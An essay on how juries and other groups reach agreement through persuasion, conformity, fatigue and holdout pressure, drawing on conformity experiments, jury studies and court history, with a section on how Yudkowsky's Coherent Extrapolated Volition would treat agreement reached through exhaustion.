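# Agreement Reached Through Fatigue, Persistence and Holdout Pressure

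## Persuasion, compliance and endurance

Juries, cooperatives and committees often have to agree before they can act. Members may agree because the arguments convinced them or because some of them gave up. Some may give up because they are tired or alone in their view, or because another day of talk would be harder on them than on the rest. Psychologists have studied this in laboratories, legal scholars in jury rooms, and economists in mathematical models of contests that the more patient side wins. The subject also bears on a proposal for an artificial intelligence that would work out what people would want if they had grown up together for longer.

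In 2008 a jury in Cameron County, Texas, convicted Melissa Lucio of killing her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, and then had to decide whether to sentence her to death. Juror Johnny Galvan, an unemployed former art teacher, recalled in The Intercept's *As Execution Looms, Mounting Evidence Points to Melissa Lucio's Innocence* (2022) that he had tried to get out of serving because he needed to look for a job and had children to support. For a time he was the only juror against a death sentence, but the others, who were also anxious to go home, pressed him, and he gave in and voted for it.

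In Texas, a single juror can prevent a death sentence, because the defendant gets life without parole if the jury deadlocks on the punishment. Galvan could therefore have prevented Lucio's death sentence by continuing to say no, but the law forbids the judge and the lawyers to tell jurors about this rule. The trial judge concluded in 2024 that Lucio was "actually innocent". The state's highest criminal court rejected that ruling by five votes to four in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). Lucio remains on death row while her lawyers turn to the federal courts.

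Pressure from the other jurors, money worries and a real argument all pushed Galvan toward agreement, and he probably could not say how much each one mattered. The argument came from a juror who pointed him to a passage in the Gospel of Matthew about people who harm small children, which Galvan, a devout Christian, found persuasive. He also told the story fourteen years later, after Lucio's lawyers had shown him facts he did not have at the trial. Most real cases have mixed causes like these, so the terms need some care.

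### Compliance and acceptance

A juror's vote does not show whether the evidence convinced them or they gave up. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, which is going along with a group in word or vote without changing one's own judgement, from private acceptance, which is changing that judgement. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) traces compliance mainly to the wish to be accepted, or at least to avoid open conflict with the group. Acceptance comes mainly from treating other people's views as evidence, which people do most when they are unsure.

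The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who developed a theory of social influence in the early 1950s, was most interested in how deeply influence changes a person. Some changes are temporary and superficial, while others last and become part of what a person believes and values. Kelman placed a third process, identification, between compliance and full acceptance, in which a person takes on a view because they value their tie to the people who hold it. Identification matters for any group whose members spend a long time together.

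Nobody can observe acceptance directly, so researchers and courts look for signs of it. A vote in front of the group, the most obvious sign, is nearly useless because people who comply without accepting the group's view vote the same way as those who accept it. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (2022) raises the same concern about research that tracks only what people say in public, since group pressure alone might explain changes in what they say.

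A better way to tell compliance from acceptance is to ask people in private. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. In one comparison, reported by Sowden and colleagues, people who answered aloud gave the wrong answer on 43% of the trials that counted. The rate was 12.5% among people who answered privately and about 1% among people under no group pressure. Roughly thirty points of the public figure therefore look like compliance, and the eleven or so points between the private rate and the baseline look like acceptance, even on a task with an obvious right answer. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covered 48 articles published since 2004 and found conformity of this general sort across many settings.

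Asch used different people in the public and private conditions, and the private group may have felt like outsiders and reacted against the others. Sowden and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same people both ways. They asked 21 women to judge the shade of squares on a scale of about 100 points from white to black, after three confederates had given answers about 15 points off. The women spoke their answers on some trials and typed them out of the group's sight on others. Typed answers moved about 1.5 points towards the wrong answer, and spoken answers about 4.3. The study therefore found both kinds of influence in the same people, doing the same task. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to say which is larger.

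Outside a laboratory, people are usually asked for their private views late, and they have reasons to shade their answers. After Harvey Weinstein's 2025 retrial in New York, which ended in one conviction, one acquittal and one charge without a verdict, two jurors swore that they had voted guilty only because others bullied them. One of them said that in a secret ballot he would have voted not guilty on all three charges, as Sisak (2025) reported in *Harvey Weinstein lawyers claim cancel culture infiltrated jury room*. Public questions can pick up little more than hints of such private dissent. The other juror said that when the court asked the jurors whether they agreed with the verdict, she paused, hoping to convey her discomfort.

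It is unclear whether the two jurors' sworn statements are reliable. Two members of the same jury had already disputed the foreperson's complaints of mistreatment. Prosecutors called the statements "inconsistent and implausible", according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), and noted that a juror who now described threats had told the judge during deliberations that he saw only "playground stuff". The judge let the conviction stand, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Harvey Weinstein Loses Bid to Toss NY Sex Assault Guilty Verdict* (2026). Jurors who regret a famous verdict may remember more pressure than there was, but they may also underreport pressure while still deliberating.

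The remaining test is whether the agreement lasts. A view that someone adopted only to please a group should fade once the group disperses. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, researchers showed 37 children how their peers had rated the attractiveness of faces and had the children rate the faces a day later. Faces that the peers had rated higher still got higher ratings than faces on which the peers had agreed with the child. Faces that the peers had rated lower showed no lasting effect. The effect of higher peer ratings only just reached statistical significance, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding about children.

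Whether a juror's view lasts can mislead in both directions, though. Galvan later changed his view of the sentence, but he did so after learning new facts, and a sincerely persuaded juror might have done the same. A juror who votes against their own judgement may also find reasons for the vote afterwards, because it is uncomfortable to think they sent someone to prison, or worse, for no good reason. Their compliance then becomes acceptance, and a test a year later will not detect the original compliance.

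The laboratory tasks leave out endurance. Asch's participants answered in seconds and faced only the discomfort of disagreeing. Galvan also faced a delay cost, meaning what a participant loses for each unit of time without agreement. Every extra day in the jury room was a day without looking for work. When delay costs differ, the side that loses less by waiting has an advantage unrelated to the strength of its case. A tired person may change only their vote, but their judgement may change too if they stop looking for counter-arguments and come to believe what everyone else keeps repeating. That person would answer sincerely in a private ballot and might hold the view for years. The change would count as acceptance under both tests, though most people would hesitate to call it persuasion.

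### How groups decide

How much these pressures matter depends on how many people have to agree. Majority rule requires more than half the votes, a supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two-thirds, and unanimity requires everyone to say yes. Many cooperatives and activist groups use consensus with blocking, in which members talk until nobody objects strongly enough to block, or stop, the proposal. A member with reservations can usually stand aside and let it through.

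For rules that count votes, the arithmetic is short. If a group has *n* members and a proposal needs *q* votes, then *n* − *q* + 1 refusals are enough to defeat it. For a group of twelve:

| Rule | Needed to pass | Refusals that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7 votes | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 8 votes | 5 |
| Ten of twelve | 10 votes | 3 |
| Unanimity | 12 votes | 1 |
| Consensus with blocking | no block | 1 block |

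In the last two rows, a single holdout, a member who refuses to join the majority, can stop everyone else. This happened in the 2018 trial of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. One juror, Paula Duncan, said the jury would have convicted him on all 18 counts but for one woman, the Boston station WHDH reported. The others repeatedly urged her to "look at the paper trail", but she did not change her mind, and the four days of deliberation brought some jurors to tears. The jury convicted him on eight counts and could not reach the agreement the law requires on the other ten.

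The same rule that gave her this power also explains why the others spent days working on her. If ten votes had been enough, they could have outvoted her on the first afternoon and had no reason to press. When a group needs everyone's assent, the majority cannot go around a dissenter, so it has to change her mind, change her vote or accept failure. The rule rewards refusing and it rewards pressing, and both take stamina. (It can also make a majority listen to someone it would otherwise ignore, which is the usual argument for it.)

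The result of a deadlock also matters, because it favours members who prefer that result. In a Texas capital case, a deadlock over punishment means life in prison, so a juror who opposes death can prevent a death sentence by holding out. In the Manafort trial, a deadlock led to a mistrial on the unresolved counts, which prosecutors could in principle retry. In a cooperative, a deadlock usually leaves things as they are, which suits members who oppose change.

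### Growing up farther together

In all these cases time is limited, because people eventually need to eat, sleep or earn a living. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a proposal in 2004 under which that limit might disappear. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that if people could make a superintelligent machine do anything, they should have it act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

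In the essay, volition differs from choice. Its example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would want under better conditions of this kind. The essay imagines an AI doing this from a detailed model of the person's mind.

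Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) "in poetic terms" as what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and "had grown up farther together". The AI should rely on the result where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes support one another, and it should extrapolate and interpret as people would want. Yudkowsky sets out separate rules on coherence for how strongly people must agree and how much a strong minority wish can count.

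The first three conditions concern one person at a time. If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. If he thought faster, he would see a simpler plan that he would otherwise need a week to find. The third condition, being more the person he wished he were, applies when Fred wants to kill a man named Steve out of hatred but also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier self.

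The word "together" means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model the person someone would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell", partly because people do influence one another and a model without that influence would be less accurate. He also wants the AI to capture "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where "memetic" refers to the way ideas spread from person to person. People become kinder partly through living with others and having to answer to them, and an extrapolation that left this out might lose some of what is best in them.

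Yudkowsky did not treat all social influence alike. He wrote that coherent extrapolated volition "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating", and gave the example of a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Pressure in a jury room is harder to classify than that example, because it can feel like argument to the jurors, and some of it is argument.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, leaves "together" out of its short definition and lists more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and better self-knowledge. This does not quite remove the problem, because its example of what considering more arguments might do is someone set on revenge who could be "talked out of that" in a long conversation. It still matters how long the other person talks and whether the listener can leave.

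The 2004 essay has a firm rule for ordinary life. When a friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", a helper should accept that and not claim to know the friend's wishes better. Galvan could have said the same to the other jurors. The rule applies to people because their guesses about one another are unreliable and their motives for meddling are strong. The essay says that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and it accepts wishes that a person would recognise only after "extended education and argument". Those wishes would then seem obvious in retrospect, but so can a view that someone reached through exhaustion.

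Public compliance may be the smaller worry here, because an AI with a good model of each mind could see that a simulated juror had voted against their own belief, and could ignore the vote. Changes in belief are harder to handle, because the AI would be reading the beliefs themselves. A simulated mind could also experience far more time than passes outside the simulation, and the poetic definition does not specify how far "farther" goes. People who talked for a thousand years might well end up agreeing, some because they had learned something and others perhaps because they had stopped arguing with companions who never gave up. By the end, even those who gave up might sincerely hold the view they had once resisted. What would then distinguish them from the people who had grown?

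## How jury majorities bring holdouts round

Juries are the best place to study how a group wins over its last dissenters, because the law requires them to agree and researchers can question jurors afterwards. But researchers can almost never listen to the deliberations themselves. A University of Chicago team taped several federal juries in 1955, and the protest that followed led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, according to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies. Most knowledge of real deliberations therefore comes from jurors' memories or from court records of votes and deliberation times.

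### The first ballot

Two members of the Chicago project, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, interviewed jurors from 225 trials and worked out how each jury had split on its first ballot. In more than 90% of the trials, the jury reached the verdict that most jurors had favoured on that ballot. Kalven and Zeisel concluded in *The American Jury* (1966) that deliberation "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined".

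Later figures are close to theirs. In 2000 and 2001 the National Center for State Courts, a US research body, surveyed felony juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) reports that juries that began with a strong majority, such as eight of twelve, ended with that majority's verdict nearly nine times out of ten, whether it favored conviction or acquittal. *Anger at Angry Jurors* (Abramson, 2007) counts 11 acquittals among 89 juries that started with a strong majority for conviction, and 3 convictions among 71 that started with a strong majority for acquittal.

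These numbers do not measure pressure alone. Many cases are not close, and if the evidence is strong, most jurors will see it at once and the rest may see it after an hour's talk. The first ballot also does not record what jurors thought before anyone spoke. Jurors in the four courts reported that their first vote came, on average, well after deliberations began. About a fifth said they began to lean one way only during deliberations, and 24% changed their minds during them. Kalven and Zeisel's conclusion that talk hardly matters does not follow if much of the talk comes before the first vote.

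Death-penalty juries, which must be unanimous to impose death, show more exactly how many votes a side needs. The law professor Scott Sundby, in *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (2010), drew on interviews, averaging three hours each, with 152 jurors from 37 California cases. Only three of those juries agreed on the first ballot. Sundby combined the California cases with 53 from South Carolina:

| First-ballot votes for death | Ended in death | Ended in life | Deadlocked |
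|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 37 | 0 |

Juries with nine first-ballot votes for death always returned a death sentence, and juries with seven almost never did. The South Carolina cases may slightly inflate the number of life sentences, because a deadlocked jury there automatically produces one. But California has no such rule, and the pattern there is the same. All fourteen California juries with five or more first-ballot votes for life chose life. In two other cases, the vote for death rose to nine and to ten during deliberations before a few jurors who held out for life brought the rest back to a life sentence.

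In these juries, a seven-to-five majority for death usually collapsed, so jurors were not simply joining the larger side. The direction of the vote mattered as well as its size.

Asch also ran variants of his line experiment in which one other person gave the right answer. Participants with such a partner conformed to the majority much less often, but when the partner joined the majority halfway through, conformity fully returned. When a jury brings round three dissenters one after another, the last is left in much the same position as the participant whose partner switched.

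### How a majority works on a holdout

Sundby heard much the same story in case after case, though juries don't learn from one another. First, the majority grows more certain. When eight or more people favour death, most of the arguments anyone hears are for death, and jurors who only mildly favoured it come to think that no other sentence is possible. One complained that the holdout was like somebody who says "H2O isn't water and 5 times 5 isn't 25". People who think an answer is obvious tend to look for what is wrong with the person who misses it. Sundby's jurors described holdouts as frightened, too emotional, naive about criminals or secretly opposed to the death penalty.

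The majority then begins what Sundby calls the "education" and isolation of the holdout. Almost every jury listed the evidence on a blackboard or on sheets of paper round the walls. Such a list can favour a death sentence, because a murder and earlier convictions are easier to list than a slow decline into mental illness. One of the last jurors to hold out for a life sentence said she could not have voted for death until the list let her look at each item on its own.

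Majority jurors also reminded the holdout that everyone on the jury had said before the trial that they could vote for death, since courts exclude people who could not. They asked what more it would take for her to do so, perhaps mutilation or several victims. They said the law, not the jurors, was responsible for the sentence, and some added that California would probably never carry it out. One holdout dreaded explaining a death sentence to her daughter, who strongly opposed the death penalty, so the other jurors rehearsed the conversation with her. Some juries also told the holdout that she alone would be to blame for a deadlock.

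By this stage eleven people are questioning one. Any of the eleven can sit out a round, but the holdout has to answer every time, so another hour of talk is harder on her than on them. Jurors who had held out for a life sentence told Sundby's interviewers that after seemingly endless rounds of this, they began to wonder whether they had misunderstood the law.

Most majorities thought they were being considerate. When one holdout asked for some space, a juror recalled, "to be respectful, we put her in the corner". She thought there while the others read and chatted, and the next vote was unanimous. The harshest treatment in the article comes from a Louisiana jury that other researchers had interviewed. Ten jurors shut out the two who wanted a life sentence for about three days, until one of the two was vomiting in the bathroom. The jury still ended with a life sentence, so isolation does not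 always change holdouts' votes.

Many holdouts changed their votes after a break, such as a night at home or a few minutes alone in the bathroom, rather than during the most heated arguments. Exhaustion alone does not easily explain this. A break may give holdouts time to reconsider, but it may also let them give in without seeming to surrender.

When the last holdout joined the majority, jurors on both sides often cried, and the others offered hugs or a pat on the back. Some juries then practised the poll, in which the judge asks each juror in open court whether this is their verdict. A juror in another study described telling a man who had been unsure until the last half hour to just say yes to the judge. Courts poll jurors partly to catch anyone who does not really agree, and rehearsing the answers largely defeats that purpose.

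### Persuaded or resigned

Sundby found that holdouts for life and holdouts for death gave way for different reasons. He argues that a juror who thinks a defendant should live will almost never vote to execute him just to end deliberations, so the majority had to convince life holdouts that they were wrong. Even those who later regretted the vote said they had believed death was the correct sentence when they switched.

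A majority for life had an easier job because it only had to convince a holdout who wanted severity that life without parole was severe enough. Many of the firmest death holdouts never accepted that life was the better sentence, but changed their votes because they dreaded a hung jury. One said, "I gave in because I didn't want a retrial". Another, when the interviewer asked why he had switched, snapped that he was "not going to spend the rest of my life here discussing it".

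Fear of what a deadlock would bring did much of the work, and the fear was often mistaken. In California a deadlock over the sentence leads to a new hearing on the sentence alone, and the murder conviction stands. Many judges refused to explain this, so jurors imagined a whole new trial and perhaps an acquittal. Life jurors on one panel used the uncertainty openly, asking the holdouts what would happen if the next jury found the man guilty of a lesser crime. (The same uncertainty made majorities for death press harder.)

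Two juries found a better way to resolve the disagreement. They agreed unanimously that the aggravating evidence outweighed the mitigating evidence, as the death holdouts believed, and then agreed to show mercy anyway, as the law allowed. One of those holdouts said he could then vote for life in good conscience. Other death holdouts stayed bitter, and one comforted himself with the thought that the defendant would catch AIDS in prison and die slowly.

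The resigned death holdouts are a clear case of public compliance, since they said their view had not changed. Life holdouts are harder to classify. They reported private acceptance, but it came after long isolation, and they had an obvious motive to believe they had been persuaded. Johnny Galvan, the Lucio juror who described both pressure and an argument that moved him, may be typical. Sundby's sample also favours the majority's account, because the project interviewed about four jurors per case and many descriptions of why a holdout changed come from people who had been pressing that holdout. The evidence about holdouts' thinking is therefore weaker than the strong evidence about what majorities do.

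### Dissent behind unanimous verdicts

The four-court survey allows a rough count of how many jurors vote against their own view. Waters and Hans had questionnaires from 3,497 jurors (a 92% response rate) and enough information on 367 noncapital felony trials. Jurors reported what verdict they would have given "as a one-person jury" if it had been entirely up to them, and Waters and Hans compared their answers with what the jury had done.

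On their most cautious measure, which uses the main outcome across all the charges in a trial, 38% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently. The figure is 46% if the comparison is with the jury's decision on the first charge, and 54% if it is with the jury's final vote. Using the cautious measure, they sorted the dissenting jurors into conforming dissenters, who voted with the jury but would have decided the case differently alone, and holdouts, whose juries hung:

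| | Would have acquitted | Would have convicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming dissenters | 108 | 161 | 269 |
| Holdouts | 59 | 23 | 82 |
| All dissenters | 167 | 184 | 351 |

According to the paper's abstract, over a third of jurors would privately have voted against their jury's decision. This appears to be a mistake, because the 351 dissenters are about 10% of the 3,497 jurors, and "over a third" fits the share of juries with a dissenter. Dissenters who went along with the majority outnumbered those who held out by more than three to one.

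Dissenters who would have acquitted held out more often than those who would have convicted, with 35% of the former hanging the jury against 12.5% of the latter. This resembles Sundby's asymmetry, in which people who favoured the harsher outcome also gave way more readily. Still, 108 jurors who said they would have acquitted went along with a conviction.

Holdouts also had more definite views than dissenters who conformed. On seven-point scales, dissenters who conformed were the least certain of their first vote and found it hardest to decide on a verdict. These dissenters rated the police about as believable as majority jurors did (4.9), while holdouts gave the police 3.5. Race, sex, age and education hardly predicted who dissented or who held out, except that Hispanic jurors who favoured acquittal were more likely to hold out than white jurors who did. Holdouts were more likely to have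 allies. When juries reached a verdict, the dissenting faction was most often a single person, but half of the hung juries had three or more dissenters.

Waters and Hans point out that some of the 269 may have read the question as asking what they thought before deliberating. A juror whom the others had honestly persuaded would then give the same answer as one who had merely surrendered. This is a serious problem, because over 40% of the conforming dissenters said they had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about 25% of other jurors. If persuasion explained all of those changes, the 269 would fall to about 160, or between 4% and 5% of the sample.

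Other jurors may have voted by the law but answered by conscience. A juror can think a defendant guilty under the judge's instructions, think the law unfair, and say they would have acquitted him if deciding alone. That juror's vote would differ from their wishes even if nobody had pressed them. Dissenters did rate the law and the legally correct outcome as less fair than majority jurors did.

Still, some of the answers point to pressure. Compared with majority jurors, conforming dissenters thought their fellow jurors were less open-minded, more often said that one or two people had dominated, and were less satisfied with the verdict (4.9 out of 7, against 6.1). The differences are moderate. The typical conforming dissenter seems to have been uncertain and to have gone along somewhat unhappily, and few describe anything like the Louisiana jury.

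### Herding and stubbornness

Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019), in *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, tried to use only final votes and deliberation times to work out how jurors' opinions change during deliberation. The data came mainly from 661 civil trials in Oregon and 2,117 in California, where three-quarters of the jury is enough for a verdict. The researchers simulated juries under different rules for how opinions change and looked for the rules that best reproduced the recorded mix of votes and times.

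Each simulated juror starts with a random opinion. Every minute the program picks one juror, who keeps their view without reconsidering it with probability *s*. Otherwise, the juror takes the majority's view with probability *p* and the minority's with probability 1 − *p*, so any *p* above one half means herding. The jury may stop at the end of each minute. It is nearly twice as likely to stop at nine votes to three as when it lacks the votes for a verdict, and almost three times as likely when it is unanimous.

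The probability *s* represents a juror's stubbornness, which starts at zero when they take up a view and grows by a fixed amount, *μ*, for each minute they keep it. After *τ* minutes, *s* = *μτ*, and once *s* reaches 1 the juror never reconsiders. While the jury is short of a verdict, stubbornness grows more slowly, by *fμ* per minute, where *f* is between 0 and 1.

*Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, gives fitted values of *p* = 0.873, *μ* = 0.070 and *f* = 0.028 for twelve-person civil juries in Oregon. In this simulation, a juror becomes immovable after about 14 minutes if there are enough votes for a verdict, and after more than eight hours if the jury is deadlocked.

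These values also give a concession rate, the chance per unit of time that someone who has not yet given in will do so. In a deadlocked jury of twelve, a dissenter has a 1/12 chance of being picked in a given minute, so the rate starts at 0.873/12, or about 7% a minute. After the dissenter has held the same view for four hours, *s* has reached 0.47 and the rate has dropped to about 4% a minute.

In this model, dissenters become harder to move as time passes, which is the opposite of being worn down. The model fit clearly worse when Burghardt and colleagues removed either the growing stubbornness or the herding. They did not test a version in which jurors tire and become easier to move, so the result does not rule out fatigue.

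They also found that juries avoid deadlock mainly because jurors hold their views less firmly when a verdict seems unlikely. A model in which deadlock affected only the decision to stop deliberating fit the data less well. The herding probability was higher in juries of six (0.956 in Oregon) than in juries of twelve. This is consistent with other evidence that larger juries hang more often, perhaps because a dissenter in a larger group is more likely to have an ally.

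The model does not account for the evidence in a case, and the researchers accept that some juries may end near consensus simply because the case was clear. They do not try to distinguish jurors who comply from jurors who are convinced, which would be hard to do from votes and hours alone. Their statistical tests also found that most of the data differed significantly from the model. For one group, twelve-person California juries after long trials, a model in which jurors do not influence one another fitted better. Some of the fitted values are also hard to take literally. After the shorter California trials, they imply that jurors on a jury of twelve with enough votes become immovable in under two minutes. It seems safest to conclude that jurors probably influence one another and that their views probably harden, but the numbers should not be used to predict a real holdout.

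### Unanimity and majority rule

Under majority rule, a holdout can lose without giving in. Louisiana and Oregon long allowed juries to convict without a unanimous vote, and in 1972 the Supreme Court upheld convictions by juries split 9–3, 10–2 and 11–1. Reichelt (2007), in *Standing Alone*, notes how heavily justices on both sides relied on sweeping assumptions about jurors' psychology.

In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries and required each to reach a verdict by twelve, ten or eight votes. Juries that needed fewer votes finished sooner. They tended to vote early and argue about verdicts, while juries that needed unanimity spent more of their time going through the evidence.

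Other mock-jury experiments in the review by Devine and colleagues had mixed results. Several found that requiring unanimity made no difference to verdicts. In one, juries that needed unanimity hung more often and took longer when the majority favoured guilt, and their discussions had more emotion, more disagreement and more sharing of information. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and the typical study gave them about half an hour, so these experiments provide little evidence about deliberations that last for days.

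Shari Diamond, Mary Rose and Beth Murphy studied videotapes of real juries, which researchers rarely get to see. The tapes showed Arizona civil juries, in which six of the eight jurors could decide the verdict. The researchers reported in 2006 that some juries stopped engaging with dissenters once they had six votes. Majority rule spared those dissenters the pressure to agree, but it also meant that the majority stopped listening to them.

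In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) the Supreme Court reversed course and required unanimity for serious criminal convictions in state courts. Louisiana's voters had already required it for new crimes, so only Oregon still allowed majority convictions for them. The natural way to study the effect of unanimity, comparing Oregon's juries before and after the decision, is imperfect because the pandemic had halted most jury trials by April 2020, when the Court ruled. Prosecutors may also bring different cases, or offer different deals, when they need twelve votes instead of ten.

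Critics of unanimity often argue that the typical holdout is a crank. In 1997 the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen described four Washington trials that hung 11–1 because of a juror the others thought unreasonable, including one who said God had forgiven the defendant. Abramson notes that this evidence was anecdotal. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington found that holdouts spoke as much as other jurors and remembered the testimony and the law about as well. They differed mainly in their views of the deliberation and the right verdict. Accepting 10–2 verdicts would also leave many deadlocks, because half of the hung juries in the four courts had at least three dissenters.

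The two rules seem to leave roughly similar disagreements in different places. The civil juries that Burghardt and colleagues studied rarely reached complete agreement before they stopped, and often one or more jurors were still opposed in the recorded vote. Criminal juries in the four courts needed unanimity, and much of their disagreement shows up only in the private questionnaires. Unanimity probably buys more discussion at the price of more compliance, and the evidence is too thin to say which matters more for getting the verdict right. (Some courts compromise by accepting a majority verdict after a set time.)

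### Eleven other opinions

A holdout who gives way may simply be reasoning well. Eleven people have heard the same witnesses and reached the other conclusion, and it would be odd to treat that as no evidence at all. Suppose that each of twelve jurors has the same chance *r* of judging correctly whether the defendant is guilty, that their errors are independent, and that guilt and innocence start out equally likely. If a juror finds the vote eleven to one against them, the odds that the majority is right are

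(*r* / (1 − *r*))¹⁰ to 1,

because the juror's own judgement cancels one of the eleven. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the odds are about 58 to 1. Even if each is right only 55% of the time, they are about 7 to 1. A juror who refuses to budge against those odds needs some reason to think their own judgement is unusually good.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that jurors judge independently, which is weak here. All twelve saw the same trial, so one lying witness or misleading photograph can fool eleven of them together. Some of the eleven may also have joined the majority because of the others. If each juror is right 60% of the time but the eleven votes carry only as much information as two independent opinions, the odds in the majority's favor drop from 58:1 to 1.5:1. A group in which everyone defers to the majority ends up relying on the few who made up their minds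 first. Burghardt and colleagues cite theoretical work in which correlated votes can make a jury less accurate than a single juror.

A criminal juror also has to decide whether the remaining doubt is reasonable, not just which side is more likely to be right. Odds of 7 to 1 leave a 12% chance that the defendant is innocent, which many people would call reasonable doubt. The size of the majority is even weaker evidence in capital sentencing, because the question is partly moral. California's instructions let each juror give the evidence whatever moral or sympathetic value they find appropriate. Eleven jurors who see no case for mercy may have a point, but their votes are partly moral judgments and can't be counted like repeated measurements of the same fact.

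The findings only partly fit the idea that holdouts defer to the majority's judgment. Conforming dissenters were less certain than other jurors, and unsure people have the best reason to rely on others. But someone who defers for good reasons comes to believe that the majority is probably right, and would probably give the majority's verdict when a questionnaire asks for their own. Those who gave a different verdict had not deferred in this sense, unless they misread the question or answered by conscience. Sundby's death holdouts had not either, since they said they still thought the majority was wrong.

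A juror learns how the others see the case on the first ballot, and that is when the size of the majority should influence them. If the other eleven keep their votes after hearing a lone holdout's reasons, that is a little new evidence, although the holdout has also kept their vote after hearing the majority's reasons. Repeating the vote after that adds almost no evidence. A juror who weighed eleven opposing votes on Monday, still disagreed and gave in on Thursday must have heard a new argument in between or had some other reason to change their vote.

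## Tiredness, confinement and orders to keep deliberating

A juror who refuses on Monday and gives in on Thursday is probably tired, but has also lost several days' pay, spent hours in a small room with people who are angry with them, and perhaps heard the judge order the jury to keep deliberating. Tiredness can affect thinking, so a juror who has slept badly may miss the flaw in an argument or run out of replies. Lost pay and the wish to go home don't impair a juror's reasoning, but they make each further refusal harder. A night's sleep would therefore help a tired juror but not one who needs to get back to work.

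### Without meat, drink, fire, or candle

English courts once deliberately made jurors uncomfortable. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s taught generations of lawyers, wrote that the court should keep jurors "without meat, drink, fire, or candle" until they all agreed, unless the judge relented, to prevent drunkenness and needless delay. If the jurors still disagreed when the judges were due to leave town, the judges could take them along in a cart. *"Chipping Away" at Chip Smith* (Crone, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's account that fourteenth-century judges reportedly drove hung juries from town to town in oxcarts until a judgment "bounced out".

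It is hard to know how often judges enforced these rules. *Doctor and Student*, a legal treatise of 1518, accepted that a judge could let jurors eat and could call a new jury if the first would not agree. Sollom Emlyn, who edited a collection of English trials in 1730, thought juries had seldom or never starved, but he suspected that some had avoided it only because jurors voted against their consciences. He wrote that hunger could force an "outward seeming agreement" but could never inform anyone's judgement. More than two centuries later, psychologists made the same distinction between compliance and acceptance.

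American judges turned against the practice early. James Kent, a New York judge writing around 1800, called it monstrous that a verdict should rest "not on temperate discussion and clear conviction, but on strength of body". Some of his colleagues were slower to give it up. In *People v. Sheldon* (1898), New York's highest court threw out the verdict in a capital case, and Chief Judge Parker quoted Blackstone, Emlyn and Kent.

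The Sheldon trial had lasted nearly seven weeks, and the court had kept the jurors together throughout. They began deliberating at 8:30 on a Thursday evening in March 1897. By Saturday, after forty hours in a small room, their foreman reported that they could not agree. The judge answered that the question "has got to be settled" and that giving up now would almost be confessing incompetence. He moved them to a larger room and arranged their meals up to Monday morning. They agreed on Monday, after about 84 hours without beds or cots.

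Parker blamed the jurors' "exhausted bodies" and the threat of more days like the last four. The Sheldon case does not show which mattered more, but other verdicts that Parker reviewed are better evidence. In Michigan, a judge sent word to a divided jury that he was leaving, and that if they did not agree that night they might have to wait two days for his return. They reached a verdict within an hour. The jurors were hardly more tired by then, but the message had led them to expect a much longer stay. Michigan's high court treated the verdict as coerced, remarking that "the one may be right as well as the eleven".

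In December 2007, John White was on trial in New York for shooting a teenage boy. Two jurors were reluctant to convict him of manslaughter, and after four days the jury reported a deadlock. One juror had punched a wall. Thimsen, Bornstein and Miller (2009), in *The Dynamite Charge*, describe how the judge then told the jurors that they might have to come back the next day, the Sunday before Christmas. Forty-five minutes later they found White guilty. François Larché, one of the two reluctant jurors, told reporters he had decided that the process was a joke and a mockery, and "let's go home".

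Timing of this kind is fairly good evidence that the prospect of confinement changes votes, but a jury may already have been close to agreement, and a tired person may dread another day more than a rested one would. Court records are also a biased sample. A jury that hangs despite the judge's threat leaves no verdict to appeal, so the cases lawyers cite are mostly ones where the threat seemed to work.

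### The Allen instruction

By the time of the Sheldon case, judges had a milder way to get a verdict from a deadlocked jury, an instruction that American lawyers know as the Allen charge. A Massachusetts court approved it in 1851 and a Connecticut court in 1881, but it is named after Alexander Allen, the defendant in an Arkansas murder case. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Allen's conviction twice, then in 1896 upheld his third conviction and the trial judge's instruction to the jury.

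The judge had asked the jurors to listen to one another "with a disposition to be convinced". If most of them favoured conviction, a dissenter should consider whether a doubt was reasonable when it made no impression on so many equally honest and intelligent jurors. If most favoured acquittal, the minority should question its judgement in the same way. The judge also reminded them that each juror's verdict must be their own, but did not ask the majority to consider whether it was wrong.

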